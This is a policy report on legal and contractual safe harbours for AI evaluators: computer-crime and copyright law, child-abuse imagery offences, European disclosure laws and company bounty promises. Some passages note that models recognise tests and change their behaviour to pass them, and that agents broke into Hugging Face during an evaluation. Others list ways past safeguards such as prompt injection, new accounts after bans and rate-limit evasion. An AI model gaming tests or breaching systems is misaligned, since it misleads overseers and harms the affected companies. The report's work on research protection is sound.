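# Safe harbours for AI researchers and governments exchanging information on evaluation methods

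## What a safe harbour is and what evaluators and governments exchange

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not count as a violation or be punished. The term is common in tax, copyright and labour law. In artificial intelligence, it is used mainly in relation to testing. Outside researchers test AI companies' systems for flaws, and governments want to know the methods and results. Researchers who run these tests may be sued, be prosecuted or lose their accounts, and they may face further trouble if they give the details to a government. Government bodies that take part in these exchanges include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which also test AI models themselves.

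### The legal idea

Lawmakers usually attach a safe harbour to a vague standard. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its parks except where the circumstances reasonably require one. A plumber driving to a broken fountain cannot be sure that a judge would agree he needed his van. The town then adds a rule that emergency vehicles on official business may enter. An ambulance driver can now be certain that she is allowed in, because the rule covers her and no judge has to weigh her reasons. The plumber must still meet the general standard, and he may well do so.

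The certainty a safe harbour offers has limits. *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (Davies, 2020) quotes the Black's Law Dictionary definition of a safe harbour, a provision that "affords protection from liability or penalty", and follows one through sixty years of litigation. In 1959, when Congress tightened the law on secondary boycotts (a union's pressure on the customers or suppliers of an employer it is in dispute with), it exempted the garment industry. Courts at first upheld the exemption almost without qualification. Later a federal appeals court adopted a "sliding scale", under which a judge faced with an ambiguous contract clause considers evidence of what the union intended. In 2003 another appeals court held that the exemption did not protect a union from its own members' claims of unfair representation. The unions won both cases, but the exemption now carried a duty of good faith,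 although Congress had written it in plain words.

People outside a safe harbour face a different risk. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) argues that others may treat conduct outside the listed case as illegal, although the provision does not address it. In one of Morse's cases, retold in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), the Texas Education Agency told school districts in 2004 that it would not flag their special-education numbers for audit if no more than 8.5 per cent of their students were in special education. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent, and the agency dropped the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. A published list of approved testing techniques could have the same effect on AI research if university lawyers or funders read it as a list of the only techniques allowed.

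### Three protections under one name

In AI policy the term covers three protections that have little to do with one another.

One kind of safe harbour protects the person who tests an AI system. It may be legal, protecting the tester from lawsuits and prosecution, or technical, keeping the tester's account open and free of rate limits. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief that grew out of a 2024 open letter and paper by Longpre and colleagues, describes a review of seven leading developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, and their terms of service often prohibited the research.

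Another kind of safe harbour protects people who share information. A researcher may have full permission to probe a model but not to tell a government what she found, because she signed a confidentiality clause or because the test uses somebody's trade secrets. Conversely, an agency can promise to keep her material confidential, but it cannot waive the company's claims against her. A researcher who deals with governments needs protection for both testing and sharing, and this report covers both.

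In the remaining use, a safe harbour protects a developer that passes an audit from liability to people its product injures. California's SB 813 is an example. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defence (one that defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves her facts) in any suit over personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The staff analysis, California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), considered a hypothetical fleet operator who notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could recover damages from neither the operator nor the developer. The analysts also feared that certifiers competing for customers would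 lower their standards.

Supporters replied that the technology changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could keep the standards current. Trial lawyers who opposed the bill pointed out that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account. The bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. Axios' *Bill spotlight* recorded that the bill still did not fully advance that year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-changed version on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is hardly a safe harbour, since it is close to what the trial lawyers had said courts could already do.

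Protecting developers from liability can also work against testers' interests. An injured plaintiff would want to use an outside researcher's findings in court, but a developer with immunity has less reason to care about them.

### What an evaluation method consists of

An evaluation method is everything needed to run and interpret a test of an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is free, open-source software for running such tests, and its guide divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

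Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find security holes in computer code. The dataset holds 100 short programs, each with one planted hole, and the line number of each hole. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. It can be a single prompt asking for the faulty line, or an elaborate set-up in which the model runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. The scorer compares the model's answer with the right line number. For questions with no single right answer, the tester can have a second model grade the answers.

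An evaluation's result depends heavily on the solver, which includes the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that bring out what a model can do. If a model has a one-in-five chance of finding a given hole on each independent try, ten tries give it a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of finding it at least once. A government will therefore get very different accounts of the same model from a tester who allows one try and one who allows ten.

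The last step of the method is to calculate the statistical uncertainty in the result. If the model finds 62 of the 100 holes, and the programs are a fair sample of the kind the tester cares about, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from roughly 52 to 72 per cent, so a rival model that finds 68 is not clearly better. CAISI and a sister laboratory at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), devoted a whole publication to the statistics of testing, which NIST announced in *New Report*.

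Each part of the method is sensitive for its own reason:

- **Tasks.** Once the 100 programs are on the open web, they can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then recite the answers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme launched in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026).
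- **Elicitation.** A set-up that makes a model good at finding holes for a tester does the same for a burglar. Nor does the danger stop at one product. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, note that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, so details published before everyone has a fix can expose many companies' users.
- **Scoring.** A developer who knows exactly how the scorer works can tune a model to please it without improving the skill the test was meant to measure.
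- **Results.** Stanford HAI's researchers name fear of exposing flaws as the reason few companies help outside testers. A bad result can also delay a product, and if the developer has traded shares or is raising money, it could move a price. Advance knowledge of the result would then be worth something to a trader.

Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Circulating test scenarios widely would presumably make them easier to recognise.

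Keeping everything secret also causes problems. Stanford HAI's researchers complain that companies do not release evaluations in a form others can reproduce, so neither governments nor independent researchers can check the companies' safety claims. This has led to interest in controlled exchange, where a government sees the tasks and prompts and the public sees less.

### First, second and third parties

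Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by the tester's distance from the company. In first-party evaluation the company tests its own system. In second-party evaluation it hires or contracts an outsider. A third-party evaluator has no contract with the company for the work. (Every user of a chatbot has accepted its terms of service, which are a contract of a kind, but accepting them does not make anyone the company's evaluator.)

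The press uses these labels more loosely. NPR reports that in mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced what it called embedded third-party evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will have access much like that of employees. Under the definition used here, Accenture is a second party. It also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the company's tools. Many of the "independent verification organizations" that California will designate under SB 813 will be second parties too, since they are allowed to charge the firms they assess market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

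METR, a non-profit evaluator, is harder to classify. It takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Longpre and Appel allow for grey areas along the scale. An evaluator's distance from the company matters because third-party evaluators, who have no agreement with the company to rely on, most need a safe harbour.

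### Four flows of information

Information about evaluation methods moves along four routes, and the sender risks something different on each.

**Researcher to company.** In computer security, the established way for researchers to report a flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix it and then, after an agreed time, the public. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report for AI in which researchers would name the system, describe the flaw, give the steps to reproduce it and, for bad outputs, state how often they appear. The steps and the frequency amount to a small evaluation method. They write that many researchers now report nothing, or tell a single developer when several have the same flaw. The company may respond to a report by banning or suing the researcher.

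**Researcher to government.** Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave CAISI findings on the reliability of AI agents for use in its testing guidance. The researchers were responding to an open request with their own research, so the legal risk was slight. The risk is greater when the material is unpublished or belongs partly to someone else. SB 813 will make this kind of exchange regular by requiring each designated organisation to send the state an annual report that summarises its methodologies. The organisation may black out trade secrets and security matters.

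**Government to researcher.** Governments give researchers software, such as Inspect, and guidance, such as the CAISI draft that the Princeton group answered. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated tests of language models, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. Open guidance puts nobody at risk, but a researcher who receives hidden tasks must keep them hidden.

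**Government to government.** In July 2026, Singapore's AI institute posted guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, on its site. The guidance does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, and it refers readers to other documents, including the CAISI draft and a METR protocol, for the special problems of testing AI agents. Work that a researcher gives to one government can therefore reach several others, and she may want to agree on terms for further sharing before she sends anything.

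### Whom each protection binds

The table runs from the weakest source of protection to the strongest.

| Source | Whom it binds | Who remains free to act |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | The company that makes it | Other companies, prosecutors, injured third parties |
| A prosecutor's policy | Prosecutors in that department | Private plaintiffs, prosecutors elsewhere |
| A contract | The parties who sign it | Everyone else |
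| A statute | Courts, prosecutors and private plaintiffs in the jurisdiction | Foreign authorities, and the legislature that can amend it |

A company can make its promise to anyone by posting it on a website. HackerOne (2026), a firm that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard text for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. The text covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another firm's model, the bank's promise does not bind the model's maker. HackerOne's help page, *Safe Harbor*, describes such a statement as a binding commitment that an organisation may not withdraw retroactively. HackerOne is describing its own product, however, and a court might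 disagree.

The leading example of a prosecutor's policy is the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, which covers the main US anti-hacking statute. Under the policy, as revised in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research, meaning testing solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote safety or security. The policy states that it is guidance for government attorneys and creates no enforceable rights. It also does not affect civil suits under the Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a company could still sue a researcher whom the department declined to charge.

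The order of these two is debatable. The policy addresses the more serious threat, prison. But the offences at issue require access without authorisation or beyond it, so a company that publicly authorises testing of its own system not only promises not to sue but also removes much of what a prosecutor would have to prove.

A contract is firmer than either, since a researcher can go to court if the other side breaks it. It can also spell out matters that a public promise leaves vague, such as whether she may show her results to a government. But an evaluator who signs a testing contract with the developer loses independence by becoming a second party. A contract with a government agency avoids that and can secure confidentiality, but it does not restrain the developer.

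Only a statute binds a plaintiff who never agreed to a safe harbour. How much protection the statute gives depends on its wording and on how judges interpret it. SB 813 in its final form is a statute, but it gives a developer only a piece of evidence to present in court.

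## Checking which laws a test may break and which exemptions exist

No single statute governs the testing of AI systems. Different laws apply to different steps of a test, such as logging in, bypassing a security measure or storing what the model produces, so a researcher has to check each step separately. Suppose she plans three studies of a commercial chatbot that can also draw. The loan study tests whether it gives worse loan advice to people with foreign names. The file study tests whether a cleverly worded document can make it hand over another customer's files. The image study tests whether it will draw sexual images of children. The loan study is ordinary social science and the file study is computer security. If the chatbot produces the images in the third study, the researcher will have created material that is a serious crime to make or possess.

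### Access without authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. Sending code or commands in order to cause damage is a separate offence. The Act applies to almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. A company's spending on investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum.

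In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy limited its use to police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they may lawfully see. The majority compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also put information off limits.

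The loan study is probably safe under this reading. The researcher has an account and types ordinary questions into it, so her access is authorised even if the company's terms forbid her research. Breach of those terms is a matter of contract, which the next section covers. A federal trial court had already taken a similar view in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by academics who wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination. It held that they would not be committing a crime under the Act if they broke the websites' terms by creating fictitious job seekers.

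The file study is riskier because another customer's files are off limits, and being able to trick the company's chatbot into fetching them doesn't mean the company has authorised access. Security researchers often avoid this problem by opening two accounts of their own and trying to get from one into the other, which tests for the same flaw without involving a stranger's data.

Her position also changes if the company tells her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a firm kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, and switched internet addresses to get round a block. A federal appeals court said that breaching terms of use would not by itself violate the Act, but held that the firm's access after the letter did. An AI researcher who receives such a letter and opens a new account would be in a similar position. It is less clear how a court would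 treat an automatic suspension with no explanation.

### Where the Justice Department's policy runs out

The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research applies to access "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation ...".

The file study fits this definition well if she handles the data carefully, but the loan study does not, because nobody can use a chatbot's bias to break into a system. The word "solely" could also be a problem for a study that looks for security holes and biased answers in the same session. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said of the policy that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. In 2024, Harley Geiger and Tanvi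 Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. When HackerOne published its own standard text in January 2026, Cohen still cited the lack of further guidance as a reason for companies to act.

Another part of the policy, unrelated to security research, gives the loan study some help. The department said in 2022 that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is very close to what a researcher does when inventing loan applicants.

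The policy also covers only federal charging decisions, so the researcher could still be prosecuted under state computer-crime laws or sued by a company that has spent $5,000 investigating the file study.

### Getting round technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had DVDs and similar media in mind, but the section also applies to computer programs because they are copyrighted works. If a phone maker ships an encrypted AI model on its handsets and the researcher breaks the encryption to run the loan study on the model directly, she may violate section 1201 even though she owns the phone and copies nothing. She might have a defence if the encryption protected only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because it is unsettled whether copyright covers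 weights. But weights usually come packaged with software that copyright clearly covers.

A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it treated every run of an automated script as a separate act, 1,000 runs would cost at least $200,000.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions. One covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device she works on, or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. She could therefore look for security holes in the model on her own phone, but she would need the company's permission to look for them in a model on its servers. Under the regulation, the exemption "is not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability under other applicable laws".

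The three-yearly exemptions under Section 1201 apply to the ban on circumvention but not to the separate ban on supplying tools for it. If a researcher's evaluation method includes a program that breaks a phone maker's encryption, she may be free to use the program but not to share it. Section 1201 also has a permanent exception for authorised investigative, protective, information-security and intelligence work by American federal, state and local governments and their contractors, but not by foreign governments. Information security here means the protection of government computers, so a contract to test a commercial chatbot would have to fit one of the other categories.

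### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

In the Copyright Office's 2024 triennial rulemaking, a petitioner asked for a new exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes it. The existing security exemption already covered research on security holes, and the petition was meant to cover the rest of this research. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and academics including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre supported the petition. They met with the Office that August and asked it to protect good-faith research "not limited to security or safety", according to the Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

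Opponents thought the request too broad. They called its evidence a "sparse, undeveloped record", according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, and saw the request as a late attempt to extend the security exemption to generative AI. Supporters answered that it was limited to computer programs and to people doing good-faith research under set conditions, which is how the Office had framed other exemptions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office in these proceedings, favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner also supported an exemption.

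The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered, but wrote that the harms described to her "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. A copyright exemption cannot reopen a researcher's account that a company has closed. She concluded that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a further ground for the refusal, that there was too little evidence of section 1201 deterring this kind of testing.

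The reasoning is more useful to researchers than the result. Geiger and Chopra report that the Office did not regard these common techniques, on their own, as circumvention under section 1201:

- writing prompts that get past a model's guardrails, including prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads);
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting round a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time.

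Geiger represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding and had reason to present the outcome as a partial win, but he and Chopra say that it "is not an exemption". The Office's reading may persuade a judge, but no court has to adopt it. It also does not cover other statutes. Opening a new account after a ban may not violate section 1201 but may still amount to unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Power Ventures found after Facebook sent it a letter. Breaking encryption to study bias also remains risky, because it is not security research and the Office did not clear it.

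Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals on 28 October, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and will go through the full procedure. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption among the renewals sought, so that exemption should continue until October 2030.

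The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including the medical one. Its page on the proceeding names only a class on the repair of computer programs, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI trustworthiness research. If one of the classes does cover it, supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Evidence from researchers who gave up a particular study because of a particular lock would help, since thin evidence counted against the last request. If no class covers it, the deadline for requests has passed and the next round's exemptions will not take effect until 2030.

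### Material that is illegal to produce

The image study raises a different problem, because its output would be illegal even if the company gave written permission and the prompts came from a valid account.

American federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The possession statute provides a defence for someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence does not cover producing the images, and a test that sends hundreds of prompts to a badly protected model could generate three or more within minutes.

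British law is similarly strict about making and possessing such images, including artificial ones that look like photographs. It provides a defence for someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An AI tester might try to rely on this defence, but would have to persuade a criminal court that testing a product counts as preventing crime.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a clearer route, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. The government intended the power for AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes this imagery online. The power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it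 would bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks of illegal material and to protect testers' well-being.

The amendment gave ministers the power to make regulations but did not itself authorise anyone. Even once the Bill is law, a tester would need to check that the clause was in force, that ministers had made the regulations and that her own organisation had been authorised. If any of these conditions is not met, the ordinary offences apply to her. An academic working alone is in neither of the groups the government named, so the scheme may leave out the third-party evaluators who have the least protection elsewhere.

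Researchers who are not authorised to test directly whether a model can produce sexual images of children can check separately whether it will draw sexual images of adults and whether it will draw ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both is more likely to be able to combine them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test because it cannot show whether the developer's safeguards would block the combination. For intimate images of adults, testers can use pictures of consenting volunteers, but no such consent is possible for children.

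Possessing text can also be illegal. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include bomb-making instructions that a tester has obtained from a chatbot. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and since 2019 it has stated that academic research can be one. This exemption suits AI testing better than most because it depends on the purpose of the work and does not require a security flaw. Evaluators outside universities can still plead a reasonable excuse, but the Act does not specifically mention their work.

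### Belgium, Portugal and the British plans

Some European countries protect security researchers by law. The table compares Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 2024 with the exemption that Portugal added to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find flaws and improve security by reporting them, with no gain beyond normal professional pay |
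| Whom to tell | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
| When | A short notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 | Immediately after discovery |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | No phishing, theft of passwords, malicious software or attacks that knock a service offline |
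| Afterwards | No publication without the centre's consent | Deletion of any data obtained within ten days of the repair |

Both countries protect researchers only if they report to a government body. An American researcher may worry that telling the government will get her into trouble, but a Belgian researcher loses her exemption if she doesn't. In exchange for the exemption, Belgian researchers give up some control over publication, which academics in particular may find hard to accept.

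Neither law was written for AI, and the scope of each depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, which both laws implement, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. The file study clearly qualifies. A prompt that turns a customer-service chatbot into a writer of scam emails might qualify, since the directive's definition of a cyber threat includes harm to a system's users and to other people. A tendency to give worse loan advice to people with foreign names almost certainly does not, because it harms customers without anyone exploiting it. The researcher may not need an exemption from hacking law to ask a chatbot about loans, but she might well want protection against breach-of-contract claims, and these laws focus on criminal offences.

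In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers an offence and has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they respect certain safeguards. The defence he described was limited to security, so anyone who wants it to cover other AI flaws would need to persuade the government to widen it before the wording is fixed.

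A case in Malta shows what can happen without such a law. In October 2022, computer science students at the University of Malta found a flaw in FreeHour, a timetable app popular with Maltese students, that gave them access to other users' personal data. They emailed the company to explain the flaw and asked for a reward. The company went to the police, who searched the students' homes that November and seized their equipment. Prosecutors later charged three students with computer misuse and a lecturer who had proofread the email as an accomplice. The first hearing was not held until March 2025. That month the cabinet recommended a pardon, and in July the prime minister, Robert Abela, announced that it had agreed to a presidential pardon for everyone involved.

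The pardon spared the four a trial, but it came more than two and a half years after the email and did not establish that reporting a flaw in this way was lawful, so the next Maltese student to find one could not rely on it. A law like Belgium's or Portugal's would at least have given the students a list of conditions to check beforehand, though they might not have met all of them. Telling only the company would not have been enough in either country, and in Portugal the request for a reward could have disqualified them from the exemption.

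### What American lawmakers offered in 2026

Several American states passed laws on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, and others are considering them. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten measures in seven states. Four of the measures had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. disclose.io, which campaigns for organisations to adopt policies that protect people who report flaws, found that none of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or contains a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model.

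The provisions closest to an exception support this finding. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. A tester can therefore send the state her findings, but this provision does not protect the testing that produced them. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing AI research from the duties it places on developers. This helps a university that builds a large model, but not a professor who tests someone else's. Several bills contain the words "good faith", but apply them to developers' statements or to employees who report wrongdoing.

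Connecticut's law goes furthest, defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. A test the system's owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack under the law, and a developer does not have to plan against it. But the developer may still treat the test as misuse and close the tester's account. The definition also does little to help a third-party evaluator who has no authorisation.

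disclose.io also argues that the state laws could make testing harder indirectly. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and to guard against catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the state, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No ordinary test comes near those figures. A developer cannot wait for a billion-dollar attack before acting, however, so it restricts the skills that might lead to one. Draft guidance from NIST concedes that use of a model for security research may be hard to tell from misuse "without additional context". The developer's filters will then stop some researchers along with the criminals, and the new laws give it a reason to keep them strict.

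disclose.io is careful to label the last step of this argument as an inference. Companies refused many such requests before any of the laws existed, and no statute orders them to. The filters themselves are real enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that commercial models refused to help with their forensic work, and they turned to an open-weight model on their own machines. NIST's draft also suggests giving "verified organizations" early access to models that are good at finding security holes. This would suit a large laboratory better than a researcher working alone.

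The main bill in Congress on oversight of advanced AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would create a federal office where the public could report incidents, but it has no provision on security research. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law that only barred lawsuits against good-faith testers would probably survive, because it would impose no new duties on developers. A state law that required developers to keep testers' accounts open might be easier to challenge, although it does not clearly fall within any of those areas.

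### Proposals for a statutory safe harbour

disclose.io suggests two small changes to the state bills. One is to copy Connecticut's wording on authorisation. The other is a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems that the user is authorised to test. As disclose.io admits, the bills do not require this anyway. Its argument is that a company's lawyers would be more willing to let such research through if they had a sentence to cite. That is plausible, but the sentence would not stop a company from suing anybody, and it covers only authorised security work.

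Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, proposed a stronger protection based on Section 9 of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media data. Section 9 would have created a safe harbour for research on social media platforms. They wanted Congress to extend it to generative AI platforms, which the drafting probably left out, and to cover research on safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Unlike a copyright exemption, which they also supported, a statute of this kind could deal with several laws at once. They warned that the exemption alone would leave researchers exposed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

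The main difficulty is deciding what such a statute should cover. "Security flaw" has a fairly clear meaning, but "trustworthiness" can include discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and copyright infringement. Opponents of the copyright exemption complained about this breadth. One answer is to make protection depend mainly on the tester's conduct. A statute could cover research into any harmful behaviour of an AI system, provided the tester avoids other people's data, stops once she has shown the flaw and reports it. The loan study would then qualify as easily as the file study. The image study would still need its own authorisation, because its output would be illegal however careful the tester was.

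Another objection is that protecting more testers would lead to more accidents. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That claim is too strong, because the attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation. They argue more convincingly that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. They also report that several companies told them they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

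## Writing a company's promise to researchers

The researcher in the loan study probably commits no crime when she asks a chatbot for advice under invented names. She may still be breaking her contract with the company, which could sue her or close her account. A company can remove both threats by publishing a promise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model promise. The paper has 23 authors and came out in March 2024 with an open letter asking AI companies to adopt the promise voluntarily.

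### What testers reported in 2024

An AI company's usage policy bans customers from using its models in certain ways, such as producing hate speech or bypassing the safety guardrails. The terms of service make that policy part of the contract. A tester checking whether a model will write hate speech has to ask it for some, so she breaks the same clause as a customer who plans to post the result.

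Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe only one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open. Midjourney's terms at the time told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

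Other researchers became cautious before any company had acted against them. Some waited to see how a company treated the first person to try a new kind of test. Some tested a model's text but not its images, which were more likely to cause offence, and others showed their results only to close colleagues. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which testers can download and run on their own machines, so nobody can suspend their access.

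The evidence of legal threats is thinner. The paper cites lawsuits and threats against computer security researchers, but no case of an AI company suing someone for safety research. Its nearest example is OpenAI's argument that the *New York Times*, which had sued the company for copyright infringement, hacked ChatGPT to build its case. The paper also acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly.

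All of this came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, which they call "an imperfect sample". They spoke to people who did safety research but missed those who had been put off it, so they may have underestimated the deterrent. People who had clashed with a company were presumably keener to join such a paper, which would exaggerate how common the clashes were. The paper is therefore good evidence that suspensions happened, but it is a poor guide to how often they did.

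Its comparison of seven companies' policies is more reliable, since readers could check the documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research. Cohere permitted deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any forbidden output, but made no legal promise. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour. The paper also compared how companies treated accounts they suspected of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic described how they enforced their rules, Google and Inflection gave users some reason for a decision, and OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered an appeal, but no company did all three.

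### What the companies promise now

OpenAI has expanded its safe harbour the most. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, it extended the safe harbour to academic research on model safety. Its later bug bounty rules, published on the reporting platform Bugcrowd, protect "model issues research" that follows the rules, whether or not the researcher is an academic. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some flaws that are not security holes (OpenAI, 2026).

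Anthropic's promise has changed less. The bounty policy the company posted on 7 May 2026 still concerns its infrastructure and code, and Anthropic still reserves the right to decide who is acting in good faith. It now invites people to email it about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's guardrails. It also runs a separate bounty for jailbreaks, but applicants to that bounty test only the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

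Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks. It took a larger step by signing the European Union's code of practice for AI models, in which signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators. Meta refused to sign. Its safe harbour in 2024 covered security and privacy flaws, at the company's discretion.

### Which flaws and systems the promise covers

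Longpre and colleagues want protection for research into any unwanted behaviour, including everything the usage policy forbids. Companies usually start with security research because the practice began there. Klyman and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for research on AI safety.

A tester should check separately whether a flaw earns a reward and whether looking for it is protected. In OpenAI's bounty rules, for example, jailbreaks and bad answers are "strictly out of scope" for payment, yet the same page extends the safe harbour to people who study them. The loan researcher would earn nothing under these rules but would have a good claim to protection.

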